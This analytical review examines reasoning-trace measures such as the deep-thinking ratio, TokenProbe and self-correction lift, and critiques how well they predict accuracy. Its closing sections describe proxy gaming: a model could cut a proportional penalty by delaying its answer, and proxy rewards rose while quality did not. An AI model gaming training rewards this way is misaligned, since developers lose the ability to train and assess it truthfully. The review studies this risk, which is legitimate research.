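To choose each token, a language model passes a long list of numbers, called a state, through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the state with information from earlier tokens and passes on an updated version. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, a step called unembedding. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

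A researcher can apply the same step after an earlier layer. If h is the state at that layer and W is the unembedding matrix, then

scores at that layer = W × h.

The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, shows the prediction a model would make if it stopped at a given layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a 12-layer model that has read the sequence A B C A B. The expected next token, C, may enter the 20 most likely candidates at layer 6 but reach first place only at the last layer.

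### How to calculate the ratio

Chen and colleagues compute the ratio in five steps:

1. For each token in the response, use the logit lens to get a prediction from every layer.
2. Measure how far each layer's prediction is from the last layer's.
3. Find the settling layer, which is the first layer where this distance is at most a threshold g, set to 0.5.
4. Count the token as deep-thinking if its settling layer is in the late region, which starts 85 percent of the way through the model.
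5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of all tokens.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is a layer's prediction, q is the last layer's, and H is entropy, then

divergence = H((p + q) / 2) − H(p) / 2 − H(q) / 2.

The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. This scale assumes base-2 logarithms. The paper does not specify the base, but it is probably 2 because Chen and colleagues also tested a threshold of 0.75. With natural logarithms, the divergence never exceeds 0.693, so every token would have settled at the first layer at that threshold.

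Suppose a 36-layer model outputs "13" after an equals sign and assigns it a probability close to 1 by the last layer. The late region starts at layer 31, because 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, which rounds up to 31.

| Layer | Probability of "13" (%) | Divergence from the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 31 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 36 | 100 | 0.00 |

If the divergence is above 0.5 at every earlier layer too, the token settles at layer 31 and counts as deep-thinking. If the probability had reached 40 percent one layer earlier, the token would not count. A response in which 160 of 1,000 tokens count as deep-thinking has a ratio of 0.16.

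Layer 31 counts as settled even though another token could still have a probability of 60 percent there. When the last layer gives one token a probability of nearly 100 percent, an earlier layer meets the threshold if it gives that token only about 30 percent. The threshold is even easier to meet when the last layer spreads its probability over several tokens. If the last layer gives two tokens 50 percent each and an earlier layer gives one of them 100 percent, the divergence is only 0.31. Other things being equal, tokens predicted with high confidence are therefore more likely to count as deep-thinking, so the ratio overlaps with measures of confidence.

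The settling rule is also looser than its description. To enforce "a strict notion of settling", Chen and colleagues use the lowest divergence reached so far instead of the divergence at the current layer. But both first fall to 0.5 or below at the same layer, so the substitution doesn't change where a token settles. If the divergence fell to 0.4 at layer 15 and then rose again, the token would still count as settling at layer 15. A strict rule would require the divergence to stay at or below 0.5 in all later layers.

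Under the paper's formula, lowering the depth fraction (0.85 in the main tests) widens the late region, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. In a 36-layer model, the last two layers count as late at a fraction of 0.95, the last six at 0.85, and the last eight at 0.80. Chen and colleagues write that lowering the fraction narrows the region and reduces the ratio. This is probably a slip, because they later describe fractions of 0.90 and 0.95 as overly restrictive, which fits the formula. The remark does not affect the main results.

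### How well the ratio predicts accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort, a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant generated 25 responses to every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. For each of the 32 combinations of model and test, they sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with average accuracy across the bins. They did the same for length and four measures of confidence.

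| Measure | Meaning of a high value | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | More tokens settle late | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | Predictions are far from giving every token equal probability | 0.605 |
| Negative token count | The response is short | 0.594 |
| Negative entropy | Predictions are concentrated on few tokens | 0.571 |
| Log-probability | The model gave high probability to the tokens it wrote | 0.527 |
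| Negative perplexity | The same, on a different scale | 0.219 |

Binning inflates all these coefficients, so they are useful only for comparison with one another. The deep-thinking ratio did best on average, but preferring short responses did nearly as well and required no access to the model's layers. Chen and colleagues object that reversing the sign of token count, so that shorter responses score higher, is a post hoc adjustment. But Hassid and colleagues had already recommended short traces in 2025, so a user could have chosen to prefer short responses in advance.

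The ratio has a higher average coefficient than preferring short responses only because of one model variant, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, which did better with longer responses on three of the four tests. Without that variant, preferring short responses averages 0.746 and the ratio averages 0.677. The ratio still had the higher coefficient in 16 of the remaining 28 combinations, but its coefficient was often much lower in the rest.

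The deep-thinking ratio's two negative correlations were both on AIME 2024. The coefficient was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, compared with 0.869 for preferring short responses, and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. With GPT-OSS-20B at that effort level, the ratio's correlations were also weak on AIME 2025 (0.161) and HMMT (0.247), but strong on GPQA-Diamond (0.718). Preferring short responses and self-certainty each had three negative correlations, so the ratio was only slightly more consistent in direction.

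At least some of the log-probability and negative perplexity baselines were apparently not calculated as described. The two measures rank responses in exactly the same order, so their five bins should contain the same responses and have the same accuracies. Their coefficients can still differ because a few very uncertain responses stretch the perplexity scale, but with five bins in the same order, the difference cannot exceed about 1.22. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the coefficients are 0.616 and −0.677, a difference of 1.29, and two other pairs also exceed the limit.

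The ratio also had a small advantage because its settings were chosen using some of the test data. Chen and colleagues compared thresholds and depth fractions on GPQA-Diamond with GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, one of the 32 combinations. The correlation also depended on the distance measure. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, it was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.633 with cosine similarity between states, and −0.698 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common way to compare predictions.

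### Whether the ratio is length in disguise

The ratio tends to be lower in longer responses, so part of its correlation with accuracy could come from length. Chen and colleagues illustrate the measure with two responses by GPT-OSS-120B to the same AIME geometry problem. The correct response had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, while the wrong one, which ended with a guess, had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent.

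Multiplying these figures gives about 710 deep-thinking tokens in the correct response and 3,850 in the wrong one. If each deep-thinking token represents a unit of effort, the wrong response took more than five times as much. The wrong response has a lower ratio only because it also contains far more tokens that settled early.

Raising the effort setting had a similar effect on GPT-OSS-120B, whose ratio fell on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond even though its accuracy rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher effort the model does less work per token but writes many more tokens. They conclude that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings. An evaluator who chose this model's effort setting by the highest ratio would have chosen the least accurate one.

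Repetition may explain why the ratio falls with length. In an example that Chen and colleagues plot layer by layer, function words such as "and" and "is" usually settle early, while tokens that follow operators such as "=" settle late. The answer "13" settles earlier in later appearances than in its first. A trace that keeps restating its results would tend to have a low ratio, so a low ratio may partly reflect wordiness.

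Other measures also depend on length in this way. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 responses. The count predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.807, but after an adjustment for length the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes a test that would suit the deep-thinking ratio. The test samples 16 traces per problem and subtracts each problem's average from the score and the logarithm of length. It removes the part of the score that length predicts and checks whether the remainder still separates correct traces from incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues report no comparable test.

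Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, used a rival measure based on how much a model's state changes from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that alter the state most. Correct responses tended to show larger changes, especially in mathematics. Token count was still a competitive predictor, but when they grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses by length, their score also predicted correctness within the groups. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although question difficulty could still contribute.

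### Voting among half of the responses

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose answers, in a method called Think@n. The model starts 48 responses to a question and stops each after 50 tokens. Software calculates the ratio for each opening, and the model finishes only the 24 responses with the highest ratios. The method then selects the most common answer among those 24. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by Think@n, by a vote among all 48 responses, and by votes among 24 responses chosen in other ways.

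| Model and test | All 48 | Shortest half | Highest self-certainty | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
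| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n was never less accurate than the full vote, and its average gain was 1.5 points. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, it used 155,400 tokens per problem, compared with 307,600 for the full vote. Its accuracy gain on that test was 2 points, which is less than one problem out of 30. Another table in the paper lists the full vote's accuracy on what appears to be the same test as 90.0 percent instead of 92.7, a difference larger than the gain.

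Any rule that stops half of the responses after 50 tokens saves about half of the tokens, so the saving is not evidence for the ratio. The main results leave out a fairer comparison, a vote among 24 responses chosen at random. Such a vote might do almost as well as the full vote of 48, since the extra 24 votes change the winner only when the vote is close.

The token counts help rule out length as the reason for the gain. Once the 1,200 tokens in the 24 abandoned openings are subtracted from the total, the responses that Think@n kept on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 6,430 tokens. The average for all 48 responses was about 6,410. The two averages were within about 2 percent of each other for both models on all four tests, so Think@n was not simply choosing shorter responses. Difficulty can't explain the gain either, because all the responses in a vote answer the same question.

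### What the first 50 tokens can reveal

Using more of the response did not improve the selection. On AIME 2025, Think@n scored 94.7 percent with the first 50 tokens, 92.0 to 92.7 percent with the first 100 to 2,000, and 94.0 percent with the whole response. Each difference is smaller than one problem, so the scores don't show that 50 tokens are better than 500. The scores do suggest that any useful information in the ratio is already available at the start of the response.

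That casts some doubt on the idea that the ratio measures effort spent on the solution. Fifty tokens are less than 1 percent of an average GPT-OSS-120B response on this test, and in both example responses to the geometry problem, the model was still setting up the problem at that point. A high ratio in those tokens can at most indicate a promising start.

The measurement is also coarse. A ratio of 16 percent means that eight of the 50 opening tokens are deep-thinking, so one more or one fewer changes the ratio by 2 percentage points. If the tokens were independent of one another, chance alone would typically move the ratio by about 5 points, which is as large as the gap between the correct and wrong responses to the geometry problem.

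Other research makes an early signal plausible. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compared reasoning models with their base models. Their predictions differed sharply on only a small share of tokens, about 8 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, and these tended to come early and concern planning. A response that starts with a plan may therefore differ from one that starts by restating the question, and the deep-thinking ratio may reflect some of that difference.

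*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal states over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that used only the words. On a second set of questions, features of the question alone predicted correctness about as well as the internal states did. But the internal states still provided some signal when comparing two answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for Think@n.

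*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found a weaker early signal when predicting whether a trace would reach a conclusion. After 150 tokens, the best layer, layer 20 of 28, gave an AUROC of only 0.608. The late region used to define a deep-thinking token would start at layer 24 in a 28-layer model, so the most informative layers for predicting success may come before it.

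### TokenProbe

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, proposed a proportion called TokenProbe that does not require intermediate layers. It uses the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. Then

TokenProbe = tokens with above-average log-probability / all tokens,

where the average is the mean for that response.

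Suppose a model writes ten tokens, nine with a probability of 90 percent and one with 5 percent. The unlikely token pulls the mean below the other nine, so TokenProbe is 0.9. If the probabilities were 50 percent and 1 percent instead, TokenProbe would still be 0.9, although the model was much less sure throughout. The measure shows whether doubt is concentrated in a few tokens, not how confident the model is overall. Zeng and colleagues say it reflects the model's intrinsic degree of certainty, which is true only in this relative sense.

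They tested five models on four sets of mathematics problems. TokenProbe scores were 3 to 20 percent higher in final answers than in traces, presumably because models mostly report settled results in their answers. In every setting they analyzed, TokenProbe correlated positively with accuracy and negatively with token use. The signs of these correlations alone don't show whether TokenProbe predicts accuracy better or worse than the deep-thinking ratio.

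Zeng and colleagues also divided responses from two Qwen models into four groups by TokenProbe. Accuracy was 31.4 percent higher in the top group than in the bottom one, and token use was 57 percent lower. Easy questions could produce a high TokenProbe, high accuracy and short responses all at once.

Of four uses of "wait" examined in one trace, the two within the first 103 tokens had above-average log-probabilities and introduced useful corrections. The two later ones had very low log-probabilities, and after one of them the model used about 700 tokens reopening a step it had already confirmed. This agrees with evidence that late reversals are a worse sign than early ones, but a single trace can't show how reliably the probability of "wait" separates useful checks from wasteful ones.

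### Whether late settling means effort

The deep-thinking ratio measures how late in a model's layers the prediction for a token starts to resemble the final one. It can't measure the amount of computation per token, because the model runs every token through all of its layers, whether the prediction settles early or late. The summary for general readers on the ICML 2026 page for *Think Deep, Not Just Long* nonetheless presents the ratio as a way to tell whether a model is "genuinely thinking hard rather than just being wordy".

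Even that depends on the logit lens, which may miss a prediction that is already present. According to *PatchLens* (2026), information that later layers rely on may not appear among the lens's top tokens. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used encyclopedia text and two open models to compare the logit lens with a method that passes an intermediate state through the model's remaining layers, with limited access to earlier tokens.

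With the logit lens, the top token did not match the model's final choice at least half of the time until layer 35 of 36 in one model and layer 30 of 32 in the other. With the paper's own method, the prediction matched the final choice throughout about the last 80 percent of the layers on average, compared with at most 11 percent for the logit lens and a similar method.

Late settling may therefore show when a model converts its result into a form that the unembedding step can decode, rather than when it computes the result. The comparison is not conclusive, because Gu and colleagues' method performs much of the remaining computation itself, so early agreement doesn't mean that the later layers had nothing left to do. Gu and colleagues also tested ordinary text instead of reasoning traces, and their criterion was a matching top token instead of a divergence of 0.5.

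Another option is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer to bring that layer's prediction closer to the final one. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes it as compensating for the layers still to come, so predictions would probably settle in earlier layers. Chen and colleagues used the plain logit lens and do not report whether the correlation with accuracy holds with a different lens.

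Researchers also disagree about what late layers do. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* cites a 2025 study which found that deeper models don't use their extra layers for more complex computation. Chen and colleagues themselves cite evidence that later layers mainly make fine adjustments to the prediction. If so, a token that settles late may have needed more adjustment but not necessarily more reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested whether making tokens settle earlier or later changes accuracy.

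There are few independent tests of the ratio, and none appears to have repeated the original comparison between the ratio and accuracy. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, calculated deep-thinking tokens for three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, using the original threshold and depth fraction. They found that the measure "fires on too many tokens" to be informative by itself. But they required the divergence to stay below the threshold at every later layer, so their rule classifies at least as many tokens as deep-thinking as the original rule does.

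They then looked at tokens where the model's final state was strongly associated with the correct answer. Depending on the model and task, 63 to 94 percent of these were also deep-thinking tokens. Yauw and colleagues take this as evidence that important tokens need more computation, but we would expect this overlap anyway if most tokens in these models settle late.

Calculating the ratio also requires the model's internal states, so outsiders can use it only on models whose weights they can download. A complete trace from a closed model would not be enough. TokenProbe needs less access, because a provider could return each token's probability without revealing anything about the layers.

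## Comparing and training models by these measures

Evaluators use trace measures to compare models, and developers use them as training targets. A model that corrects itself more often does not necessarily reason better, because how often a behavior occurs does not show how well it predicts a right answer.

### How often models correct themselves

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They ran 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, three text-only and three with images, and collected 15,282 responses. Eight of the models were reasoning models, which the paper calls thinking models. The other seven were comparison models, mostly ordinary versions from the same families.

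GPT-4o read each response and marked nine behaviors as present or absent. Self-correction, in which the model explicitly revises something it said earlier, is close to self-rejection. Because GPT-4o marked each behavior only once per response, a response with one correction counts the same as a response with twenty.

The table gives percentages, with thinking models before the slash and comparison models after it.

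| Benchmark | Responses with self-correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (images) | 50.6 / 14.9 | 36.5 / 29.7 |
| MathVista (images) | 55.2 / 4.3 | 77.5 / 66.6 |
| MMMU (images) | 48.7 / 5.2 | 59.2 / 52.4 |
| LogiQA2 | 21.5 / 3.3 | 54.1 / 58.4 |
| MATH-500 | 54.6 / 12.5 | 81.4 / 74.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.5 / 7.1 | 51.4 / 51.5 |

Thinking models corrected themselves in about 21 to 55 percent of responses, while comparison models did so in 3 to 15 percent. The gap remained in most groups of responses with similar trace lengths, so length doesn't explain all of it.

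On MMLU-Pro, the thinking models corrected themselves six times as often but were no more accurate. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, they were less accurate. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that doing well on LogiQA2 depends on quickly recognizing an argument's form, which long deliberation doesn't help.

### Where a model's markers come from

A model's habit of writing "wait" may reflect its training data more than its ability. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word in 120 models and training checkpoints. They examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still used the word fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scored 91.4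 percent and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

By contrast, after fine-tuning on other models' reasoning traces, 13 of the 14 models that had not used "wait" began using it, and the median rate across all 14 was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, used "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and "but" 98.3 times. Ranking these models by how often they use "wait" would mostly be ranking the texts they learned from.

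Nyandwi and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo-3, an open model family. After supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the thinking version corrected itself in 34.5 percent of responses, compared with 1.0 percent for the ordinary version.

### Behavioral lift

To measure how well a behavior predicts success, Nyandwi and colleagues define its lift:

lift = accuracy when the behavior is present − accuracy when it is absent.

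Text models were right in 71.3 percent of responses with self-correction and 58.9 percent of those without it, a lift of 12.4 percentage points. This figure is pooled, so question difficulty could affect it. The researchers therefore also had two versions of Qwen3-4B write eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared traces for the same problem. All figures in the table are percentage points.

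| Behavior | Text models, pooled | Image models, pooled | Qwen3-4B thinking, same question | Qwen3-4B ordinary, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | +72.2 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | −13.9 | −16.1 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Confidence calibration means that the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning, while uncertainty acknowledgment means only that the model expresses doubt. Thinking models expressed doubt in 25 to 85 percent of responses, depending on the benchmark, and comparison models in 4 to 28 percent. Calibration was about equally common in both groups. The paper concludes that training for reasoning mostly increases behaviors that poorly predict success.

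For self-correction, the same-question results weaken that conclusion. In the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, self-correction has a lift of +0.267 (26.7 points), close to calibration's +0.305, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. Self-correction ranks seventh of the nine behaviors by pooled lift in text models but fifth in the same-question comparison. Pooling probably makes self-correction look worse than it is because models correct themselves more on hard questions. However, the same-question result comes from one small model and from the 132 problems on which some traces had a correction and others did not.

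This positive lift may be compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding that traces with more review and more failed steps are usually less accurate. They measured the amount of review and failure, while lift depends only on whether a correction occurs at all. Traces with one correction may be more accurate than traces with none or with many.

Pooling different models also makes the negative relationship between uncertainty and accuracy look weaker than it is within each group. For image models, the lift of uncertainty is −30.2 points among thinking models and −24.8 among comparison models, but only −16.1 when the two groups are combined. This happens because thinking models express more uncertainty and are also more accurate.

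The same problem affects the paper's result on model size. In Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images, the lift of self-correction on MathVista fell from +30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to +5.9 at 32 billion. Each figure combines a thinking version with an ordinary one. At the smaller size, the thinking version corrected itself in 64.0 percent of responses and was right 72.0 percent of the time, while the ordinary version corrected itself in 4.7 percent and was right 53.7 percent of the time. Those gaps alone would produce a lift of about 12 points, even if self-correction had no link with accuracy within either version. At the larger size, the two versions were almost equally accurate, and the same calculation gives about 1 point. Without this effect, the lift would fall from roughly 18 points to 5, which is still a large drop and may reflect better models making fewer mistakes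 that need correcting.

### Recovery from mistakes

A correction is mixed evidence about a trace, because it shows that the model made a mistake but also that it noticed the mistake. Suppose a model writes 100 traces. Fifty contain no mistake and are all right. In 25, the model makes a mistake and corrects itself, and 15 of those end up right. In the other 25, it makes a mistake and doesn't correct it, and only five end up right. Among traces with a mistake, those with a correction are right 40 percentage points more often (60 percent against 20). Across all 100 traces, however, the lift of self-correction is −13 points (60 percent against 73), because most traces without a correction had no mistake to correct.

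The real data show a similar contrast. Among responses in which GPT-4o detected at least one reasoning failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more accurate, a much larger difference than the pooled lift.

Nyandwi and colleagues also define a recovery rate, the share of responses with at least one detected failure that still reach the right answer. Thinking models recovered more often than comparison models on MATH-500 (40.8 percent against 17.8), MMLU-Pro (16.8 against 6.3) and VisualPuzzles (23.0 against 8.4). The rates were nearly equal on MathVista and MMMU. On LogiQA2, comparison models recovered more often, at 24.5 percent against 11.1.

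The name "recovery" is misleading because one of the seven failures is a lucky guess, a right answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. We can estimate how much this matters because responses with no detected failure were right 96 to 99 percent of the time. On LogiQA2, about 13 percent of the comparison models' responses were recoveries, and GPT-4o labeled 11.8 percent of their responses lucky guesses. Without the guesses, the comparison models' lead over the thinking models almost disappears. On MATH-500, about 12 percent of the thinking models' responses were recoveries and 7.9 percent were lucky guesses, but the thinking models would still lead without the guesses.

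Lucky guesses may also inflate the 39-point figure. In text models, 46.2 percent of lucky guesses contained self-correction, compared with 24.0 percent of responses with sound reasoning. Some of those models may have changed their answer and reached the right one by chance.

### A judge that knows the answer

GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it labeled each response. This is a serious problem for confidence calibration, because it may lead GPT-4o to label any confidence in a wrong answer as misplaced.

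The labels suggest that this happened. By the paper's definition, a model that reasons weakly and says it is unsure is well calibrated, even if its answer is wrong. GPT-4o found explicit doubt in 30.8 percent of the text models' wrong responses, so a fair number should have qualified, but it labeled only 0.6 percent of the wrong responses calibrated. In another test, of seven leading models on GPQA-Diamond, it labeled 794 responses calibrated, and only about one of them was wrong. A judge relying on the model's tone would be unlikely to separate right answers from wrong ones so accurately.

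The researchers defend the label by pointing out that GPT-4o called only 3.4 percent of the text models' lucky guesses calibrated, although those answers were right. The label therefore depends on more than correctness. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, and it made both judgments in the same reading with the answer in view, so "calibrated" may just mean "right, for good reasons".

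The researchers' other checks don't rule out a bias toward right answers. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1 percent of 720 labels, but this shows only that the labels are repeatable. The ranking also held when the researchers flipped up to 20 percent of labels at random, but random errors don't favor right answers as a biased labeler would. The lift of +79.6 is probably much too high, and the obvious remedy is to label the responses again with the answer hidden. The labels for self-correction and uncertainty are less exposed to this bias because both usually appear as explicit phrases in the text.

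A prompting experiment gives some support for the ranking without relying on the labels. Asking the thinking version of Qwen3-4B to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right domain knowledge and notice missing information raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 84.8 to 90.6 percent. Asking it to express doubt at every step lowered accuracy to 80.2 percent. The helpful prompt changed several behaviors at once, and labeled calibration rose by only 3.4 points, so calibration may not explain the improvement.

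### What happens when a measure becomes a target

A measure that predicts accuracy can stop predicting it once developers train a model to score better on that measure. Suppose half of a model's responses contain few "wait"s and are right 80 percent of the time, while the other half contain many and are right 50 percent of the time. A developer then penalizes the word. If the model only learns to phrase its doubts differently, every response will contain few "wait"s, overall accuracy will stay at 65 percent, and the count will no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

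*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm", meant to keep a non-thinking model from reasoning in its answers. Responses to mathematics questions averaged 0.6 of these words with the penalty and 7.3 in a run without it, or 0.21 and 0.75 per 1,000 characters. These figures imply that responses were also about 70 percent shorter with the penalty, which accounts for roughly half of the twelvefold drop in the count.

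A model can become more accurate while using fewer reflection markers. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, rewarded correct answers but reduced the reward for responses with more reflection markers or more tokens than other correct responses. R1-Distill-1.5B's responses became 53.1 percent shorter, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. However, the comparison is with the original model, so some of the gain may come from practice on the 40,000 mathematics problems used in training rather than from the reduced rewards.

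*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) avoids that problem by penalizing the markers while the model writes, without further training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy rose from 48.5 to 50.7 percent and its responses became about 9 percent shorter, so at least for that model, many of the markers were unnecessary.

### Two attempts to train away surplus thinking

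Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Let LLMs Break Free from Overthinking via Self-Braking Tuning*, used two ratios to decide where to cut the traces in a training set. The efficiency ratio is the same as Huang and colleagues' ratio of the first correct step. The other is

marker ratio = marker tokens / all tokens in the trace.

Their list of markers includes "wait", "but", "maybe" and "however". They combined the ratios into a single score:

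overthink score = 0.1 × marker ratio + 0.9 × (1 − efficiency ratio).

Suppose a trace has 20 steps and 2,000 tokens, first reaches the right answer at step 8, and contains 50 markers. The efficiency ratio is 0.4 and the marker ratio is 0.025, so the score is 0.0025 + 0.54, or about 0.54. The markers contribute almost nothing, so in practice the score measures how much of the trace comes after the first correct answer.

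The researchers made two training sets of 92,064 traces. In the "exact" version, they cut overlong traces after the first solution and one further attempt. In the "dynamic" version, they kept adding steps until the score passed 0.2. They inserted a sentence such as "Wait, I've gotten the same answer multiple times" at the cut to teach the model when to stop. Counting markers would misclassify that sentence as self-rejection, although it confirms the answer.

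A team at Amazon and Universitat Pompeu Fabra built a similar idea into the reward for reinforcement learning. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, subtract a penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer:

penalty = tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens in the response.

The penalty applies only if the final answer is right. A correct response of 1,000 tokens that first gives the right answer at token 600 loses 0.4. A model that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it at the end loses almost nothing, so the penalty discourages rechecking a right answer without discouraging corrections.

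Because the penalty is a proportion, a model could also reduce it by delaying the answer. Adding 3,000 tokens before the answer and keeping the same 400 after it would lower the penalty from 0.4 to 0.1. The trained models evidently did not do this to any great extent, since their responses became shorter overall.

The table shows average accuracy and tokens per response. For self-braking, "before" means the same model trained on uncut traces. For the Amazon penalty, "before" means the original model. Its "after" results include a round of fine-tuning on short correct responses.

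| Method and model | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-braking (exact), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 78.2 → 75.5 | 6,029 → 4,178 |
| Self-braking (exact), Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 → 45.7 | 8,576 → 3,193 |
| Self-braking (dynamic), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 78.2 → 76.2 | 6,029 → 4,643 |
| Self-braking (dynamic), Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 → 49.2 | 8,576 → 4,291 |
| Amazon penalty, Qwen3-8B | 69.9 → 69.0 | 8,298 → 6,344 |
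| Amazon penalty, Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 72.1 | 7,294 → 4,280 |
| Amazon penalty, R1-Distill-7B | 50.3 → 50.4 | 6,272 → 5,133 |

Both methods made the models write much less text, and accuracy usually fell by 1 to 3 points, which many users would find worthwhile. But all of these models would look like better reasoners by the measures used in training, even though most of them got slightly fewer answers right. Both versions of self-braking lowered accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the four tests used to evaluate that method, for all four models trained with it.

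Training probably removed some useful checking along with the repetition. Rakotonirina and colleagues noticed that their trained model confirmed answers by a second method less often, and a second method can catch errors that repeating the first would miss. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some steps classed as redundant in their ratios may help the model organize its reasoning.

A measure can also mislead in the other direction. In *First Try Matters*, models trained on traces with more reflections became more accurate, but mostly because their first answers improved.

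### Whether training weakens the link with accuracy

The most direct test would be to measure how well a ratio predicts accuracy within questions, train a model on that ratio, and then measure its predictive power again. No such test seems to exist for the thinking ratio or for any self-rejection rate. Several studies from 2026 provide partial evidence.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward based on surface features, including length, citations and legal phrasing. Responses grew by an average of 87 words, and many reached the length limit. The correlation between gains in this reward and gains in the true reward stayed near zero during training. The proxy improved without the quality it stood for, although the features may have been poor predictors from the start.

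*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. For a search agent with this problem, Verma rewarded good behavior only when the answer was correct. The Amazon penalty has a similar safeguard, since shortening a wrong answer doesn't increase its reward.

Length penalties also have weaknesses. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, reports that a short reasoning trace may mean that the request was obvious or that the model guessed. As training continued to push for brevity, the model lost its reasoning faster than it learned to keep its suggestions relevant. According to *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on total length punishes necessary steps as much as padding.

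Training on short traces may not produce short traces. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested training traces written by a model that could see the correct answer. These traces were shorter than ordinary ones and more often stated the answer near the beginning. But a model trained on them wrote longer traces and scored lower than one trained on ordinary traces. It had apparently learned to present answers without learning how to find them.

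A marker's meaning can also change without anyone targeting it. Kou and colleagues gave models the start of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error inserted, then checked whether a marker such as "wait" or "hmm" appeared within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's markers distinguished errors from correct steps better, but the model also used them more readily overall, and its rate of "wait" rose from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. An evaluator who still used a threshold set before this training would flag far too many of the model's traces.

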